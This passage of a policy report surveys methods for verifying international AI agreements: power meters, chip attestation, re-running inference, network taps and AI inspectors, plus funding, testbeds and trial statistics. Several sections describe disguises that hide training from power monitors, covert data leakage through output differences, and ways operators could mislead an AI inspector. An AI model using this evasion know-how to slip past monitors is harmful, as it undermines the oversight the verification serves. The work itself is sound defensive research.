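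If each of 100,000 chips in a large data centre had a sensor with that false alarm rate, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because Kimpson's figure is based on a single alarm. A practical system would have to combine evidence from many chips before anyone investigated. The model in the experiment was also very small, with 168 million weights, compared with between 4 billion and 21 billion in the models that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

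Kimpson's monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the verifier at least learns that something is wrong. If it contains forbidden work, the monitor may miss cheating without warning. The IAEA's baseline samples carry a similar risk, so with both methods the verifier has to supervise the first measurements closely.

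Putting one meter on the supply to a whole data centre would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this. Their software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only two meter readings a second. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the software caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the same disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get equally good results.

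All the power data in this study came from a mathematical model, including the data for the inference that the software had to distinguish from training. Real data centres have cooling equipment, batteries and many jobs running at once. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle could set off a false alarm.

#### How much computing a meter can reveal

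A computer's power use is better evidence of the type of work it is doing than of the amount. Its total energy use equals the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus overhead such as cooling. A verifier can measure the total, but the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings.

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of computing, each of which could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy. The verifier has to accept any total up to 150 units of energy, plus overhead. If the declared work used only 100, the operator could have used the other 50 for hidden work without raising suspicion.

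Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100s. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a real schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. Metering is much more useful when the verifier can also re-run the declared work. With re-running and other restrictions on the operator, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

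Counting chip-hours is easier than counting operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. The verifier could then tell how long the server had been working, though not exactly how many operations it had performed.

#### Why the sensors have to be inside

Sensors outside the building would reveal much less. An electricity company would notice a data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts but could not tell from the size of the load whether it was doing AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw that much.

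Network traffic has the same limitation. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data over the data centre's internal network, but the traffic that leaves the site is modest and irregular. A verifier would need the operator's permission to install useful sensors, just as the IAEA needs access to install its cameras.

### Secure mechanisms in chips

The evidence could also come from the chips. In a technique called attestation, the manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the fingerprint with the key. The verifier checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.

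Some AI chips already do this in a limited way. NVIDIA offers it as part of Confidential Computing, which IFP thinks chipmakers could improve greatly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes more ambitious ideas, such as comparing a chip's memory with the work the operator has declared, or limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. Such a limit would make the group inefficient for a large training run spread over many machines, but the group could still run text models well.

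Rahman and Tajdari studied how much a verifier could learn from readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. They collected nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the model or its data. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Their software recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other runs as training.

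Over five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises and then improved the software to catch them. They tested each of the resulting 20 families of disguise against software trained on the other 19. On average the software detected 92 per cent of the unfamiliar disguises, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones. Software trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another. Software trained on consumer chips often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre chips.

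These results assume that the operator has not falsified the readings. The operator's own software normally collects them and could report whatever the operator wanted, so the chip would need a protected way to take and deliver the readings. Kimpson and colleagues say that such protection does not yet exist.

Rival governments would also have to trust the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and made, which concluded that no single technique gave enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can remove a flaw that someone has built into a finished chip, whereas software can receive a security update.

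An AI verification body would have to rely on components deep inside the operator's machines, most of which come from a few companies, whereas the IAEA can choose its own cameras and have outsiders examine them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that governments would trust these companies to resist foreign governments, let alone their home governments. New chips also take years to develop, and a mechanism that required them would not cover the chips already in use.

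### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can check what a computer did by doing some of the same work again. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters cheating although the auditor examines only some of the receipts. In the design that Cankaya proposes, the process has five steps:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables, called network taps, record the data going in and out.
2. The taps turn these data into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
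3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers check them against the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. The facility reports whether the results match, and the secret data never leave it.

Each government provides its own computers to re-run the work, and the two sets of results have to match, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

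#### Getting the same answer twice

Running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different results because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many additions at once, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together.

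Small differences like these could hide cheating. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *TOPLOC* by storing a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments) the model produces. In their tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the request or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

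*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to check whether an operator ran the proper model, using no extra data from the operator. The method gives a trusted copy of the model the same random starting number as the original run and compares the copy's predictions with the original output. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a version compressed to save computing.

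An exact match would be better still, because it leaves no margin for hiding anything. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two widely used inference programs gave results identical to the last digit when the type of chip, the software and the other settings stayed the same. The only changing value the operator would have to record during operation is the number of requests the chip handles together. Some programs for compressed models did not give identical results, because they added numbers in an unpredictable order.

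Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. He used it to predict every digit of a full calculation by a small language model. A verifier could therefore check a result without owning the same chip, though the software is likely to be slow.

All three studies dealt with inference. A training run can last for months, and each step depends on the one before, so to re-run short stretches of the training, a verifier would need copies of the model saved at many points.

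#### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the operator's records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

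| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. The same 299 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million, which is the main attraction of this method for large data centres. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

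- The operator commits to all the records before learning which ones the verifier will check.
- The operator cannot predict or influence the choice.
- Each check recognises a false record with certainty. If it recognises only half of them, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299.
- The records include every computation.

The size of each record matters too. A forbidden training run might use a tenth of a data centre's computing power but appear as one entry among millions, which the verifier would almost never pick at random. If the operator had to divide the records into pieces representing equal amounts of computing, the run would make up 10 per cent of the pieces, and 29 checks would probably be enough to detect it.

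A ban on a rare use is much harder to enforce this way. If one answer in a million helps someone make a dangerous virus, the verifier must check about 3 million answers for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Checking that many may still be possible, because Cankaya envisages an automated system that screens millions of pieces of work a day.

The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of checks. If a fault makes one honest record in 1,000 fail to match, 299 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. A mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. Cankaya therefore wants the two governments to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, with the operator disclosing more at each step. The IAEA faced the same problem with stray particles.

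#### Work that is missing from the records

Re-running a computation can show that a record is false, but not that a record is missing. Network taps help with missing records because a secret computation is of little use if its results cannot leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and remove places where an operator could hide messages. Each party could watch the signals through a splitter in the optical fibre, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

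The design can still leak information if re-running tolerates small differences in a model's output, because those differences can carry hidden data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring outputs to match exactly would prevent most of this leakage, which makes the work on rounding important.

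Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports a software simulation of part of a secure network tap, but nobody has built the device. A demonstration model is expected to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. One open question is whether taps on the internal network would need to amplify the optical signal after the splitter. The target cost for the whole system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. No one has yet tested whether that is realistic.

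Hidden work also needs memory, so a verifier could require the operator to wipe a machine and prove that nothing remained on it. The engineering company Amodo Design has tried this on H200s. In *Memory Wipes*, a post on the company's blog, samdorey estimates that wiping a newer NVIDIA system would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. Few operators would accept losing a day of work for every check, so the verifier would have to wipe machines rarely or find another way to deal with the disks.

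Cryptography may eventually replace some re-running. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove, without revealing the model or the data, that a particular model produced an answer. IFP says this still requires too much extra computing.

### A trusted AI inspector

An AI inspector could look at information that no human inspector would be allowed to see. Two governments would first agree on a model, the question it had to answer and the form of the answer. They would then load the model and the operator's records into a secure computer. The model would read the records and give an answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and its memory would then be wiped.

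Of the four methods, this is the most promising for checking compliance with rules about the content of research. A power meter cannot distinguish a project on safer AI from one on more capable AI, but a model that reads the researchers' code and notes might. Short answers also limit what can leak. One yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, but 1,000 answers could reveal up to 1,000 bits, so the parties would also have to limit the number of questions.

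The operator might prepare records that mislead the AI inspector. IFP expects a constant contest between people who manipulate such models and people who fix them, and would use an AI inspector only alongside other methods. Both governments would also have to trust the model's judgment. They could inspect its code, but nobody can predict from a large model's weights how it will answer every question.

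The closest experiment tested the secure computer more than the AI inspector. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them revealing its data to the others. This showed that the parties can agree on a program before it runs on their private data. It did not test whether an AI model could reach a reliable verdict when someone was trying to deceive it, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

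### The stage each method has reached

None of the methods has reached the field trial stage.

| Method | Best evidence so far | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors on single chips | Gargiulo and Kulp: 1,610 recordings, 97% accuracy on undisguised work; Kimpson: all 188 hidden periods of training detected | Late research |
| Power meters for whole data centres | Kimpson and colleagues: simulation only | Early research |
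| Secure chip mechanisms | Rahman and Tajdari: 1,404 runs, 98.2% accuracy if the readings are honest | Research, although companies already sell basic attestation |
| Re-running inference | Cankaya: exact matches on several types of chip | Prototype software |
| Network taps | Cankaya and colleagues: detailed design and partial simulation | Research |
| AI inspector | Demonstration of jointly inspected code on private data | Early research |

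The largest machine in the metering and chip experiments had eight chips, but the network tap is meant to work on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Larger clusters have more false alarms, more cables to check and more failures that look like cheating, so results from eight chips may not apply to them.

The closest thing to a field trial is an 18-month test that the company Lucid Computing is preparing. It is planned for two servers, with 16 NVIDIA chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid promises to publish the results even if the system fails.

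Lucid also summarises a progress report by Amodo Design on what a re-running system would need. The algorithms have advanced well, but Amodo rates the security of the computers, the reporting of results, the installation of network taps and physical security as "not on track". Nobody has begun testing a complete re-running system by attacking it. The IAEA's environmental sampling also had an uneven start.

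### A few years of work for about 50 people

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but expected this to become possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Their plan relies mainly on simple verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to examine secret data.

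They reached this view despite pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might soon make a given amount of computing far more powerful. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

IFP's report, published 13 months later, sounds more sceptical. It says that none of the methods is mature and most of the promising ones have not become working prototypes. It also says that, by optimistic measures, "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide.

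The two reports are compatible, because the Oxford forecast depends on an effort that had hardly begun when IFP wrote its report. If 50 people split evenly among the four methods, each method would have about a dozen. The CTBTO's roster of inspectors alone is almost three times the size of the whole field. Proposals for consortia, testbeds and prizes are partly attempts to enlarge the field.

Because there are so few researchers, there is little independent checking. Kimpson wrote or co-wrote three of the metering studies described here, and Cankaya contributed to most of the work on re-running and network taps. Both H200 metering studies used a chip that Amodo Design hosted. Kimpson did repeat Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment with 300 recordings of his own and scored 0.933, compared with their 0.955, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result supports the method but is little evidence that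 it would work on other chips or in real data centres.

Several of the best experiments appeared after IFP's report, so the field is moving quickly for its size, but it may still be too slow for the agreements IFP has in mind. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. The five years of serious effort described in the Oxford report would have lasted until mid-2030 even if work had started immediately.

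## Funding, testing and adopting methods in an AI verification body

No organisation has the job of turning research on AI verification into methods that inspectors could use. IFP wants the United States to create one, the AI Verification Consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for AI expertise and testing, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium does not appear to exist as of early December 2026.

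### Proposals for funding

The consortium would begin by deciding which facts about a data centre's work governments and companies need to verify, and by when. It would then give grants to technical teams, arrange access to hardware and advise diplomats on possible verification measures. Unlike the IAEA, it would have its own research money, so it could pay for urgent work that no donor found attractive. But one government would lead it jointly with companies whose data centres inspectors might later visit.

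IFP thinks philanthropists could set up the consortium without the government, but it would rather include the government from the start. Leading AI companies might not cooperate closely otherwise, and officials have a better idea of what an international agreement would need to verify.

Prizes would fund some of the work. A funder describes a problem and pays only the team that solves it, so the funder loses little if everyone fails. IFP suggests two early targets: software that recognises AI training from power use and similar readings, and faster zero-knowledge proofs. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average performance gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category saw a gain of up to 150 times.

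A prize for recognising AI training would have to reward methods that resist cheating, since the software that Gargiulo and Kulp tested already recognised undisguised training reliably. Prizes suit problems with a clear end point, so they are a poor way to fund keeping a sensor's software secure for ten years. The IAEA already has trouble getting donors to pay for this kind of upkeep.

IFP also wants two US research agencies to start verification programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran Project Vela under its earlier name, would pay for complete working prototypes. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would support the underlying science, and could do so without new money from Congress. It has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, an initiative for technical problems that ordinary university and company laboratories cannot easily solve.

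DARPA, the NSF and CAISI already run a joint programme with universities. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, lists three areas: understanding how AI models reach their decisions, keeping models under control, and protecting them against attack. Compute verification is not listed, but the agencies plan to update the guide every six months and could add it without setting up a new programme.

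### What funders have committed

Funders have so far promised little money specifically for verifying AI agreements. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded a project on verifying AI safety without exposing private data. The project was due to run from April 2025 to September 2026, according to the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, which does not give the amount of funding. The government-funded institute that will host Lucid's test in Europe is contributing a site and working computers.

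Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, offers philanthropic money through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. It expected to award $2 million to $10 million for research on verification hardware, such as devices that confirm a chip's location or limit how much data it can exchange. Even $10 million is only about a twentieth of what Project Vela spent on seismology before 1970, without adjusting for inflation.

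Lucid raised $13 million from private investors in a round that closed on 4 November 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company has 15 people and sells proof of where an AI model runs. Its investors are presumably counting on commercial customers and new regulations more than on a treaty.

Nvidia has pledged a much larger sum, $250 million over five years, but for British AI safety research in general. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the company would provide computing time through its own cloud partners and that the parties had not yet agreed on anything.

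Recruiting people may be easier than the size of the field suggests. More than 100 researchers and engineers, about twice IFP's count of the whole field, attended a one-day workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop covered the broader question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, so many participants probably spend most of their time on other work. Some might move into verification if funding lasted long enough to build a career on.

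### Stability and independence

Each source of money has a different weakness.

| Source | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Grants usually last a few years, and donors' interests change | Free of governments and chipmakers, though donors may favour particular policies |
| Companies | Depends on profits and on relations with governments | Weak, because inspectors would be checking the same companies |
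| National programmes | Can last for decades, but budgets can fall sharply | Rival states may suspect the results |
| Treaty dues | Continue for as long as the treaty does, though members may pay late | Members decide together how to spend the money, but large payers have influence |

National funding can be unsteady. The Pentagon cut its yearly budget for seismic research by about three-quarters during the 1970s, although the scientific problems remained. Treaty dues alone would not solve this, as the IAEA's cash shortage in 2026 shows.

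An AI body would also have to decide how to divide the dues. Charging each state in proportion to its AI computing power would make the body depend on one government even more heavily than the IAEA does, though it might seem fair. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so it would pay about ten times as much.

The nuclear cases suggest using different funding sources at different stages. Governments and philanthropists can pay for early research, where several competing projects are useful and a failed one does little harm. Dues should pay for the secretariat's engineers, independent testing and the upkeep of equipment already in use, because inspections would suffer if a donor funding these withdrew. The body could also refuse a donated tool unless the donor pays for its first years of maintenance.

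### Shared testbeds

Researchers need expensive hardware to build a realistic prototype. IFP says a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rack-scale system, in which a cabinet of chips works as one machine, can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Longview's entire funding round would buy at most three racks and leave almost nothing for engineers.

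IFP therefore wants AI companies and cloud providers to supply hardware for shared testbeds. Researchers from government, industry and non-profit groups could tamper with the equipment and even break it, which no commercial operator would allow on machines serving customers. An AI verification body might eventually own a testbed because AI servers, unlike the spent fuel ponds that the IAEA inspects, can be bought commercially.

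The testbed Lucid is preparing will separate the people who build the system from those who attack it. Lucid will install the equipment and fix any faults. The host institute will write the test plan, and Lucid will not see it in advance. The system has to support claims about where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing, and which model they have loaded.

Lucid has also set targets in advance. Its estimate of computing from power use should be within 10 per cent of benchmark results, and the system should detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid must fix every serious security flaw found during the tests. Publishing the targets beforehand makes it harder to call a disappointing result a success. But Lucid chose the targets itself, and it says the result will not be strong enough for a treaty.

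### A contest with mock agreements

IFP also proposes a contest in which teams try to cheat one another. National AI institutes, companies and other groups would submit designs for verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each selected team would receive a small cluster, using less than one megawatt, to run real AI work.

The teams would then enter a series of mock agreements. One might allow inference but not training, and another might forbid running a particular model. Some prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and others to teams that proved someone else had broken one.

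In the contest, a team would earn money by finding a way to defeat the system. This would correct a weakness of the CTBTO's exercises, whose designers planted evidence for inspectors to find. The organisers should also arrange rounds in which nobody cheats and penalise false accusations, which IFP's outline does not mention. Otherwise a team with weak evidence would have little to lose by accusing an honest rival.

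Some forms of cheating would be hard to simulate in a contest, such as a government blackmailing an employee or hiding a flaw in a chip during manufacture. IFP wants expert judges to check the designs for weaknesses to such attacks before the contest begins. It also accepts that no contest is likely to match what the best intelligence services could do against a real agreement.

### A pilot data centre

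Components that work separately may interfere with one another or slow a data centre too much. IFP wants the consortium to coordinate a pilot in which a complete verification system runs alongside advanced AI work at a reasonable cost. It expects this to take several attempts, and it wants intelligence agencies to look for ways to evade the system.

IFP gives no price for the pilot, but it cites estimates from the research organisation RAND for a data centre secure enough to protect AI models from theft by foreign governments. RAND estimated that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million. A verifiable data centre would need different equipment, so these figures indicate only the likely scale of its cost. Even the proof of concept would cost about twice as much as the CTBTO's exercise in Jordan.

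### Who would host the trials

Companies and research institutes can volunteer their own buildings for tests, but a foreign government may not accept the results. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, suggests Australia as a host. A country with leading AI companies might inspect them leniently or use inspections to learn their rivals' methods, but Australia has none. It also has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development.

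The Lowy Institute suggests that the Australian government support voluntary pilots, in which operators would install verification equipment and admit researchers. Engineers could design new data centres to include the equipment. Australia also has experience as a host, with 21 of the CTBTO's monitoring facilities on its territory. But neither of its relevant agencies is currently responsible for AI verification. Its safeguards office deals with nuclear and chemical agreements, and its AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million over four years, has no explicit verification mandate.

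The article concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. A trial in Australia could still show that a sensor works in a busy commercial building. It would be less useful for testing the sensor on the largest training runs, because companies in other countries carry these out.

The United States and China could also host trials for each other. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a precedent from nuclear arms control. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors checked the output of an American plant in Utah. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes two Joint Verification Experiments that the United States and the Soviet Union held, the first at the Nevada Test Site.

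For AI, each country could install the same sensors in one data centre for the same period, under the same rules. Neither would have to open its most sensitive site, and each would have a reason to treat the visitors fairly. IFP recommended using a September 2026 US-China dialogue on AI risks to start discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they or a third party would do the checking.

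The organisers should keep a second site ready, whichever countries take part. When Sri Lanka withdrew, the CTBTO was able to move its exercise to Namibia because Namibia had already offered to host it.

### Whether rivals would trust the hardware

IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could reduce other governments' confidence in the technology. It would prefer that several governments take part in the research, or at least be able to observe it, but it considers speed more important. Putting speed first makes sense for early experiments, because nobody has to rely on a laboratory prototype. It is riskier for a finished device, because China would have good reason to suspect a sensor that American agencies had designed, paid for and tested.

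Each government could instead build its own sensor to a shared specification. Inspectors would clamp both sensors around the same power cable and compare the readings. Neither government would have to rely on the other's engineers, and if one had tampered with its sensor, the readings might differ.

Another safeguard is to make more devices than necessary and let the suspicious party dismantle some of them. If someone has altered 5 sensors in a batch of 100, dismantling 20 at random gives about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5. This works only if an expert can recognise the alteration, which is much more likely with a simple current sensor than with an advanced chip.

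Software is easier to share. Lawfare notes that everyone involved can inspect code "down to the byte", as OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did in their demonstration. The parties still need some assurance that the computer is running the code they inspected. All three organisations are from friendly countries, so the demonstration provides little evidence of whether American and Chinese agencies could work together this way.

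### What a trial can prove

A method that catches every attempt to cheat in a trial may still miss some later. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts to cheat, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate |
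|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that misses 22 per cent of cheats would still catch twelve out of twelve about one time in twenty. A single miss greatly increases the amount of testing needed, because it then takes 93 attempts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the method misses no more than 5 per cent of cheats.

This calculation covers only trials in which someone tries to cheat, so the 22 per cent limit does not apply to the IAEA's 12 trials of environmental sampling. The mock-agreement contest would produce such trials, but slowly. If six teams each took part in five rounds and cheated half the time, they would make 15 attempts. Detecting all of them would give a limit of 18 per cent.

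A method's false alarm rate needs a separate test. If a body makes 1,000 checks a year and the method wrongly flags 1 per cent of those on honest operators, the body should expect about 10 false alarms. If two of the checks involve real cheating and the method catches both, only about one alarm in six would be genuine, and an accused government could reasonably reply that the accusation was probably wrong.

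Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the expected number to one a year. But proving such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 2,995 checks of honest work without a single false alarm. It may be easier to require two methods to agree. If each has a 1 per cent false alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same check only 0.01 per cent of the time, or about once in ten years. However, requiring agreement would miss more cheating. If each method detects 90 per cent of cases, both would detect only 81 per cent. The methods' errors also may not be independent. A cooling fault, for example, might affect both a power meter and the temperature readings from the chips.

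#### Why chosen sites weaken the figures

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the cases inspectors will meet later, but organisers usually choose sites where the host is willing and the method has a fair chance of working. Suppose a method detects all 59 attempts in trials at modern data centres but would miss every attempt at older ones, which make up a fifth of all data centres. Organisers would infer a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, while the true rate across all data centres would be at least 20 per cent.

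Repeated tests can also look more independent than they are. Gargiulo and Kulp's 680 recordings of disguised training are good evidence about the four disguises they tried, but for predicting how the software would cope with a fifth, the effective sample size is closer to 4 than to 680. Even if the software had easily recognised all four, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate against new disguises would be 53 per cent, and a real cheat would choose the disguise most likely to work.

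An AI body should choose some trial sites at random from a list of suitable data centres and let an outside team invent the disguises used in the trials. It should also report results separately for each type of chip and site, because an average can hide a complete failure in one group.

### Conditions for adoption

The six stages from a stated need to routine use could also serve an AI body. Each stage needs a condition for moving on.

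| Stage | Condition for moving on, or for staying in use |
|---|---|
| Stated need | States agree what the method must detect, how quickly, and how many misses and false alarms they will tolerate |
| Research | A second laboratory gets similar results on other chips |
| Prototype | People who did not build the device can install and run it, and testers have checked whether it leaks secrets |
| Field trial | The method stays within the agreed limits at several sites, against disguises that an independent team has chosen |
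| Authorisation | The secretariat accepts the evidence, another team has looked for weaknesses, and states agree to the access |
| Routine use | The method continues to pass regular tests |

Engineers can estimate how often a verification method will miss a violation, but governments have to decide how much risk they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), neither number came from a technical expert. Negotiators of an AI agreement may bargain in the same way, but they should at least set their risk limits before a trial, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

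#### Provisional use and baselines

The verification body could first use a new method provisionally, letting inspectors ask questions about a suspicious result but not use it to support a formal accusation. The IAEA did something similar when it collected baseline samples for about two years before making sampling part of routine inspections.

Provisional use should end on a fixed date unless states renew it. Otherwise a half-tested method could become permanent because nobody wanted to reopen the argument. The secretariat should also be careful about how much it tells operators during this period, because a state that learned the outcome of every check could use the provisional year to practise evasion.

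Before using a power meter or any other method to detect unusual activity, inspectors need a supervised baseline of permitted work. They should also re-run a sample of that work to confirm that it contained nothing forbidden.

#### New chips and failed methods

A change of hardware can make earlier tests out of date, as Rahman and Tajdari found when they took software trained on consumer chips and tried it on data-centre chips. New equipment for the IAEA can take several years to authorise. With a similar delay at an AI verification body, an operator might replace its chips before inspectors were allowed to use a new sensor.

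The amount of retesting should depend on the change. After a software update, a technician might spend a few hours replaying a standard set of permitted and forbidden work. A new type of chip would need fresh laboratory recordings and a short field trial. If someone redesigned the sensor, an independent team should look for new weaknesses before inspectors relied on it again.

The body also needs a way to withdraw a method that fails. Staff should be able to suspend it immediately if a test team defeats it or false alarms exceed the agreed limit. Member states could then decide whether to abandon the method, but they should not have the sole power to suspend it, because a state that feared detection could use a minor fault as an excuse to stop inspections.

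Inspectors would also have to review earlier findings that depended on the failed method. This would be easier if they had kept the original readings, but stored readings can be stolen. The operator could partly solve this problem by keeping the readings and giving the verifier only their hashes.

### An illustration with power metering

Suppose an agreement lets declared data centres run existing AI models but forbids training, and states want to use power meters to enforce it. The research results in this example are real, but the requirements and trial are invented.

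States first write down what they need. The meters must detect at least 95 per cent of training runs on more than 1,000 chips within 24 hours, and may cause no more than one false alarm a year at each data centre. The readings must not reveal customers' data or the model's weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, have used this method to detect training on a single H200 chip. Before engineers design a device, a laboratory unconnected to either study should repeat the work on several types of chip and on racks running a mix of jobs.

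The prototype is a sealed sensor that clamps around a power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their software worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Slower electronics would be cheaper and might reveal fewer secrets, though testers would have to confirm this.

Twelve data centres in several countries, including both rival countries, volunteer for the field trial. At each one, an independent team starts five hidden training runs without telling the people watching the meters when. If the people watching the meters detect all 60 runs, the upper limit on the miss rate is just under 5 per cent for similar sites and disguises.

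The limit on false alarms takes longer to test. If no false alarm occurs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the yearly rate is about 3 divided by the number of years observed. Bringing this down to one false alarm a year would take three years of honest operation at one data centre, or three months at twelve if they are similar enough to pool their results.

During authorisation, the secretariat reviews the trial results while engineers from a country that did not help build the sensor try to fool it. The member states then approve the method, and each grants access to its own data centres. Granting access could take much longer than the trial, as it did with environmental sampling.

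Inspectors begin by recording supervised baselines and using the method provisionally for a year. After an alarm, they first check the sensor, then ask the operator for an explanation, then request a re-run of the recorded work. If the operator installs new chips, alarms from those machines do not count as evidence until technicians have retested the method. If a test team later hides training for a whole day, the secretariat suspends the method and relies on counting chip-hours until engineers fix the problem.

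### Objections

One objection is that it is too early to build any of this, because governments have not agreed on limits and might choose ones that these tools cannot check. Panda writes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expects the same for AI. The timing of the test-ban treaty supports this view.

Panda nevertheless recommends preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The international seismology group began work 20 years before the test-ban treaty, so negotiators could build on its results when the politics changed. Baker (2023) also warned in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states might agree on what to limit but be unable to make a deal because nobody could verify it.

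Waiting could also leave governments with cruder choices. IFP says a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar conclusion in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* and adds that better tools would let the data centres restart.

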